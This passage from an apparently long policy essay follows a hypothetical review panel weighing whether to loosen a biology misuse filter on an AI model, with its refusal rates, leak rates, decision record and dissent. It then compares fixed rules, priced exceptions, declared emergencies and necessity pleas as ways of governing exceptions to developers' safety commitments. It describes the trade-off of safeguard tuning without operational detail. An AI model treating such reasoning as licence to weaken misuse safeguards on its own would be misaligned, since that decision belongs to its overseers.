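Moving from the current filter to Option C spares researchers 1,200 refusals for each extra harmful request that gets through, compared with only 50 for moving from Option C to Option A. The numbers of requests are guesses, but the 24-fold difference between these rates depends only on the percentages in the option table. Option C spares researchers most of the refusals that Option A would, while letting through a small fraction of the extra harmful requests.

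The panel must still decide whether Option C is better than refusal. It asks specialists to read the 20 harmful test requests, in the set of 1,000, that only the retuned filter lets through. Nearly all concern material in undergraduate textbooks, so the panel follows the developer's examples and rates the loss as light. It rates the gain as moderate because Option C removes half of the wrongful refusals. The evidence is reliable on both sides, so *W* is (1 × 1) / (2 × 1), or 0.5, and Option C passes.

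### The decision record

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Request** | On March 16, the developer asked to switch off the biology filter for all users, with no end date. |
| **Decision** | On April 1, the panel refused the request unanimously. By two votes to one, it approved a narrower exception. |
| **What changes** | The developer may use the retuned filter (Option C) on this model from April 6. |
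| **End date** | July 5. The developer may apply once to renew until October 3. The exception ends early if vetting opens or the rival adds comparable safeguards. |
| **Trigger** | Proved. On the same tests, the rival's model let through 45% of harmful requests and the developer's 2%. |
| **Aim** | To bring wrongful refusals of researchers' requests to 1% or less. The developer first recorded this concern on February 10. The panel gave no weight to lost customers. |
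| **Suitability** | Option A would reduce wrongful refusals from 4% to 0.5%. Option C would reduce them to 2%, which is partial progress. |
| **Alternatives** | Option B meets the aim with much less added danger, but cannot start before October. |
| **Balancing, Option A** | Serious loss on plausible evidence; moderate gain on reliable evidence. These tie, so the developer has not met its burden of proof. |
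| **Balancing, Option C** | Light loss and moderate gain, both on reliable evidence. The gain outweighs the loss. |
| **Dissent** | One member rates the loss under Option C as moderate and would keep the current filter. |
| **Conditions** | The developer repeats the tests monthly and restores the current filter if more than 5% of harmful requests get through. It tells the government about the rival's safeguards and publishes its progress on vetting. |
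| **Reviewers** | The developer paid the panel in advance for a fixed term. The panel saw all test results and the internal messages about the request. |
| **Left out** | The test requests and the subjects on which the retuned filter is weaker. The panel agrees that attackers could use them. |

### Where careful reviewers could differ

Suppose another reviewer thinks the panel underrated the harm to researchers. Projects now often chain many requests together, and Weidener et al. and Wintermute et al. both point out that one refusal can stop the whole chain. If a task takes 20 requests and each has an independent 4% chance of refusal, about 56% of tasks will have at least one refusal. The share is about 33% under Option C and about 10% under Option A. This reviewer rates the gain from Option A as serious (*W* = 2/4), so Option A now passes against the current filter.

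Option A still shouldn't win, because the developer could use Option C instead. Compared with Option C, Option A reduces refusals by only another 1.5 percentage points, which the reviewer might call a light gain, while most of the serious loss remains. On the same evidence, *W* is (4 × 1/2) / (1 × 1), or 2, and Option A fails. If a reviewer rated this further gain as moderate, the result would again be a tie, and the filter would stay on because of the burden of proof.

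The dissent over Option C is harder to resolve because neither view rests on an obvious mistake. The dissenting member accepts every figure but points out that twice as many harmful requests would get through, and that a single success could kill thousands of people. This member considers both the loss and the gain moderate, which makes them a tie, and under the same burden of proof a tie means keeping the current filter.

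| Question in dispute | What depends on it | Would more testing settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Are refusals under Option B really below 1%? | Whether Option B meets the aim | Yes, with enough requests |
| How many researchers could get through the vetting? | Whether Option B meets the aim for researchers as a whole | Yes, a trial of the vetting would show this |
| How many attackers could get through it? | Whether Option B protects the public better than Option C | Largely, if testers submit false applications |
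| How dangerous are the extra requests under Option C? | Whether that loss is light or moderate | Partly |
| Would attackers use the rival's model anyway? | How reliable the evidence of the loss is | Hardly, because testers cannot observe most attackers' choices |
| How much do interrupted projects matter compared with a small added chance of mass death? | Both ratings of the gain | No |

Showing that a filter refuses fewer than 1% of legitimate requests can take hundreds or thousands of test requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological designs, reports that the system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. With 95% confidence, this result shows only that the true rate is below 1.03%. Another 11 plans without a refusal would have brought the figure under 1%. If a filter refuses 0.8% of requests, as in Option B, the panel would need roughly 7,000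 legitimate requests to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence. Those requests would also have to resemble researchers' real work, since 7,000 variations on a few templates would reveal little about requests worded differently.

Researchers who fail the vetting, or never apply, keep the current filter and its 4% refusal rate. For the average refusal rate across all researchers to fall to 1%, vetted accounts would have to make about 94% of all researchers' requests. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their proposed uses, which a large university can supply more easily than a scientist working alone. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, objects that such schemes could shut out academics outside the major research centres, including in Brazil.

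If vetted accounts made only 80% of the requests, the average would be 1.44%. A strict reviewer would conclude that Option B missed the target. Another would consider 85% of the improvement the developer wanted to be substantial, and would still refuse Option A. A trial could measure the share of requests that come from vetted accounts, but the reviewers would also have to decide whether it is acceptable for the remaining refusals to fall mostly on scientists at poorer institutions.

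If more than one in ten attackers passed the vetting, Option B would let through more than 4% of harmful requests and protect the public less well than Option C. Testers could estimate this share before October by applying with invented laboratories and borrowed credentials, though a well-funded attacker might prepare a better application.

Testing can narrow the dissent over Option C but may not end it. If a larger test found that the extra requests were all harmless in practice, the dissenting member might accept that the loss was light. If a few were dangerous, the majority might change its mind. But the members could agree on exactly what gets through and still disagree about how much danger to accept in exchange for 12,000 uninterrupted requests. Wintermute and colleagues conclude from the wide differences between companies' refusal rates that there is no consensus on how much research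 value to give up for safety. If the dissenting member would vote the same way even if refusals fell to 1.5% instead of 2%, the panel should publish the disagreement as it stands.

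## Comparing the test with fixed rules, permissions and penalties

The panel in the biology case needed sixteen days, thousands of test requests and the developer's internal messages, and it still split two to one. A developer or regulator could instead choose one of four simpler approaches that governments have long experience with. It could forbid exceptions, sell them, allow them in declared emergencies, or excuse a breach afterwards if the developer had no alternative.

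### Rules without exceptions

Under a fixed rule, the reviewer asks only whether the developer complied. If the developer promised to keep its filter on, it must do so whatever a rival does.

The best defence of such rules comes from Frederick Schauer, who doubted that weighing constrains anybody. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991), which summarises his book *Playing by the Rules*, defines a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it serves its own purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Officials who judged each driver individually would avoid those mistakes but make others. Schauer asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. He also thinks people may reasonably give up the power to make exceptions, in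 case they underestimate how often they are wrong. A developer can give up that power when it writes its commitment, before it has a launch at stake.

Suppose developers make 100 requests for exceptions and 10 deserve approval. A fixed rule against exceptions would block all 100, which is a mistake in 10 cases. A reviewer who is 85% accurate on both good and bad requests would make 15 mistakes, and 13 or 14 of those would be wrongful approvals, the more dangerous kind. The reviewer would have to be right more than 90% of the time to make fewer mistakes than the rule. But if 50 of the requests deserved approval, the rule would lead to 50 mistakes and the reviewer would still make 15. Fixed rules therefore work best where good requests are rare and nobody can undo a wrongful approval, as when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model above its biology threshold.

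A fixed rule fails when it is so burdensome to keep that its author repeals it. Schauer accepts that judges may need some power to revise rules as a "pressure-release valve". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 even though the promise had an exception for rivals' conduct, so a version without that exception is unlikely to have lasted longer. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* describes another way rules fail. If drivers know that a rule is only a rough calculation of how to travel safely, they will judge each case for themselves and make the errors the rule was supposed to prevent. A developer's staff know their thresholds are rough, so they will be tempted to do the same.

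Penalties can discourage this, but Schauer points out that people dislike punishing someone whose breach turned out well. He suggests punishing only breaches that prove mistaken, but very severely, so that people break a rule only when they are nearly certain they are right. This would work badly for AI safeguards if "mistaken" meant that harm followed. In the earlier example, an exception added a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm over a year, so a reckless developer would escape punishment 999 times out of 1,000. In the remaining case, thousands of people might be dead and the company unable to pay. The penalty should depend instead on the evidence the developer had when it acted.

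### Exceptions at a price

A developer could also pay to suspend a safeguard temporarily. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) shows how a similar option can keep a trade agreement stable. It models two governments that have agreed to lower their trade barriers. In each period, domestic firms put an unpredictable amount of pressure on each government to raise them again. A government can keep the agreement, pay to escape it for one period, or break it without paying, which ends cooperation for good.

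Write *B* for what the government would gain by raising its barriers now, *k* for the price of escape, and *K* for the highest price at which it would rather pay and return than leave. Then the government:

- keeps the agreement if *B* is smaller than both *k* and *K*;
- pays and escapes if *k* is no larger than *B* or *K*;
- leaves if *B* and *k* are both larger than *K*.

The government pays voluntarily because it wants to remain in the agreement. An international body only checks the payment and tells the other governments, which tolerate the escape because they may need one themselves. Governments escape constantly if the required payment is too low, and the first severe shock ends the agreement if it is too high.

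Rosendorff and Milner find some support for this in the history of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. A government that used the GATT's escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or face retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but invoked the antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970. The escape clause also had a stricter standard of proof, so the threat of compensation or retaliation was not the only difference. In the negotiations that created the WTO, governments weakened this penalty by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use. A developer facing a heavy penalty for using an exception would likewise look for a route with a lighter one, such as an amendment.

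In an invented example, a developer would lose $1 billion in contracts and staff if it abandoned its commitment. Releasing a model ten weeks early would usually be worth $300 million to it, but occasionally $2 billion.

| Price of the exception | Usual launch, worth $300 million | Rare launch, worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Pays | Pays |
| $500 million | Keeps the safeguard | Pays, then restores the safeguard |
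| $1.5 billion | Keeps the safeguard | Abandons the commitment |

The price works only if it is above the usual gain and below the cost of leaving. In the earlier example, a price based on expected deaths would be about $12.5 million for ten weeks. That would be far too low, because this developer would pay it at every launch, and California's maximum fine is even lower.

The main obstacle to using penalties is that a developer may lose little besides goodwill by abandoning a voluntary promise. Anthropic faced criticism for doing so but no penalty. A government that leaves a trade agreement, by contrast, loses access to foreign markets. If leaving has almost no consequences, any penalty large enough to deter a developer will drive it out. A regulator could change this by making participation a condition of government contracts.

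A fixed payment that would ruin a small company would barely affect a large one, so a share of revenue would be fairer. A required delay may be better still. For example, a developer that went ten weeks without a safeguard could have to delay its next model by twenty weeks, which would remove much of the competitive gain. WTO rules generally make a country that has protected an industry wait at least two years before protecting the same product again. Limits like this help when only the user of an exception knows how badly it needs one. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements between governments with this kind of private knowledge. Developers have it too, because they know better than any reviewer what an early launch is worth.

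But a price measures only how much the developer wants the exception, not the danger to other people, whom no payment can compensate if they die. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties mostly have no clauses for temporary escape, and suggest this is because leaders face less unpredictable domestic pressure over arms control than over trade. The damage one escape could do seems at least as good a reason. Priced exceptions suit duties whose breach does little lasting harm, such as a deadline for publishing a report.

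### Declared emergencies

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Britain used for the Belmarsh detentions, lets a state suspend some rights in a national emergency without asking permission. This is called derogation, and it is the fastest lawful way to depart from a duty while telling the public. The state must tell the Council of Europe what measures it has taken and why, and notify it again when they end. It can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery.

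*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) counts 586 derogations by 33 states from the European and American human rights conventions and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also identifies 1,193 cases from 1977 to 2007 in which a state bound by at least one of these treaties was in an emergency for some or all of a year. States derogated in only about 20% of those cases.

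With other factors held constant, stable democracies had about 2.5 times the odds of derogating, and states whose courts could overrule the executive had about twice the odds. The states that derogated were not mainly the most repressive. The data show whether courts had the power to overrule the executive, but not whether they were willing to use it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain that governments derogate to gain time from voters and judges by assuring them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that voters and judges cannot punish has little reason to announce a derogation. Stable democracies were also more likely to state which rights they were suspending and for how long.

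The pattern may not hold for every kind of emergency. *Pandemic Pass?* found that derogations during COVID-19 did not fit it. Guatemala filed 18 derogations under the Covenant, and Peru filed 17.

If developers behave like these governments, the ones with strong boards and outspoken staff will declare their exceptions, and the others will quietly break their commitments. An empty register of exceptions would then be poor evidence that developers were keeping their commitments. Punishing a declared exception more harshly than a concealed one would also be a mistake.

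Derogation is best for sudden emergencies when waiting is dangerous. A developer might need to give software maintainers early access within hours. It would tell the regulator at once and face a full review within two weeks. The procedure fails when the emergency becomes permanent. States that had derogated once were more likely to do so again, and Israel has kept a derogation in force since 1991. Peru accounts for 264 of the 586 derogations, partly because its constitution limits each state of emergency to sixty days, after which the government can declare another.

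International tribunals usually accept a government's claim that a threat exists, so they rarely help at the first step. A notice of derogation doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) used declared emergencies to test whether human rights treaties constrain governments. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite his earlier finding that autocracies increased their violations of most of the Covenant's rights during emergencies.

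### Necessity, and those who helped cause it

A state can sometimes justify breaking an obligation that has no exception clause. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, sets the conditions for this plea of necessity:

- The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community.
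- The obligation must not itself exclude the plea.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

The state defends its action after taking it. Even if the defence succeeds, the state must comply with its duty again once the peril ends, and it may still owe compensation.

The plea would suit a developer facing an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the commitment. Suppose a hospital is under cyberattack, the developer's filter is blocking the engineers trying to restore its systems, and nobody can reach the reviewer. The developer switches the filter off for that hospital for six hours. Its plea would be strong if no other tool could have done the job. The plea would fail in the ten-week biology case because there was a lawful alternative, which defeats the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient. That is stricter than the necessity stage of proportionality review,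 where an alternative counts against the exception only if it is reasonably available.

The bar on contribution matters most for AI. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's justification for abandoning a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. The judges did not think the environmental danger was imminent, and added that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, foreign investors sued over its emergency measures. One tribunal, in *CMS* (2005), found that the government's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. Another, in *LG&E* (2006), found that the investors had not proved this. Because tribunals can reach different findings about the same crisis, a reviewer who adopts the bar should settle in advance who must prove contribution or its absence.

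A developer that helped drive the race may have created the pressure it now cites. But if building frontier models counted as contributing, a bar on developers that contributed would exclude every leading developer and become a fixed rule. International lawyers avoid this problem by requiring a substantial contribution. A reviewer could therefore look for specific conduct, such as releasing the first model of its kind with weak safeguards or lobbying against a law that would have bound the rival. Suppose a developer announces a June launch, and its rival moves its launch from July to May and skips its safeguards. The developer should have to show that the rival would probably have released an equally unprotected model anyway.

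The bar would considerably weaken the collective-action argument, because a company could no longer rely on a race that it had substantially accelerated. But applying the bar to every request could hurt the public. If giving maintainers early access would make a severe cyberattack less likely, refusing it because the developer behaved badly last year would punish the public for the developer's conduct. The bar should block exceptions that protect the developer's place in the race. Where an exception would reduce the danger itself, the reviewer should approve it and make the developer pay, much as a state may still owe compensation for a breach that necessity excuses.

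### Clauses that a party judges for itself

A treaty can also leave the decision to the state that wants the exception. The GATT's security exception covers action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that the WTO had no power to review its decision.

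In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that it could review Russia's use of the national security exception. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency and whether Russia had acted during it. It said that political or economic differences alone would not count as an emergency. Russia could define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith and the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

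Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is partly self-judging, because the company itself assesses whether a weaker safeguard would meaningfully increase the overall risk. A reviewer who followed the panel's approach would independently establish what the rival had done, and would not treat lost customers as an emergency. This kind of review could suit cases where the developer has to keep its reasons secret but outsiders can check whether the triggering event happened.

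Plausibility is far too low a standard for ordinary requests. The panel did not ask whether a milder restriction would have protected Russia, or whether the harm to Ukraine was excessive. Switching off the biology filter for everybody in the last section's case would meet this standard, because it would plausibly help researchers. A party used to judging for itself may also ignore a reviewer who disagrees. In 2022 WTO panels found no emergency that could justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States said it would keep them.

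### Choosing a design

A single commitment can use different designs for different duties. A developer could adopt a fixed rule against publishing dangerous weights, a fee for late reports, and permission to take urgent, reversible steps in a declared emergency. It could leave other requests to proportionality review. Only proportionality review compares the gain with the loss case by case, so it is the most open to the objections to balancing and depends most on a good reviewer.

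| Design | Measurable trigger | Trusted reviewer | Severity of possible harm | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | None needed, but breaches must be easy to see | Needed only to check compliance | Extreme or irreversible | Immediate answer |
| Priced exception | None needed, but payment must be visible | Needed only to confirm payment | Low and reversible | Immediate, once paid |
| Declared emergency | A sudden event that outsiders can confirm | Can come later, if somebody can punish abuse | Serious, where delay is also dangerous | Immediate, with notice |
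| Necessity plea | A grave and imminent peril, even an unforeseen one | Needed afterwards | Extreme if the developer does nothing, slight if it acts | Immediate action, slow judgment |
| Self-judging clause | Essential, because little else is reviewed | Needed for the facts and good faith | Low, or where the reasons must stay secret | Fast |
| Proportionality review | Facts that testers can check | Essential, with full access | Serious but reversible, where milder options may exist | Days to weeks |
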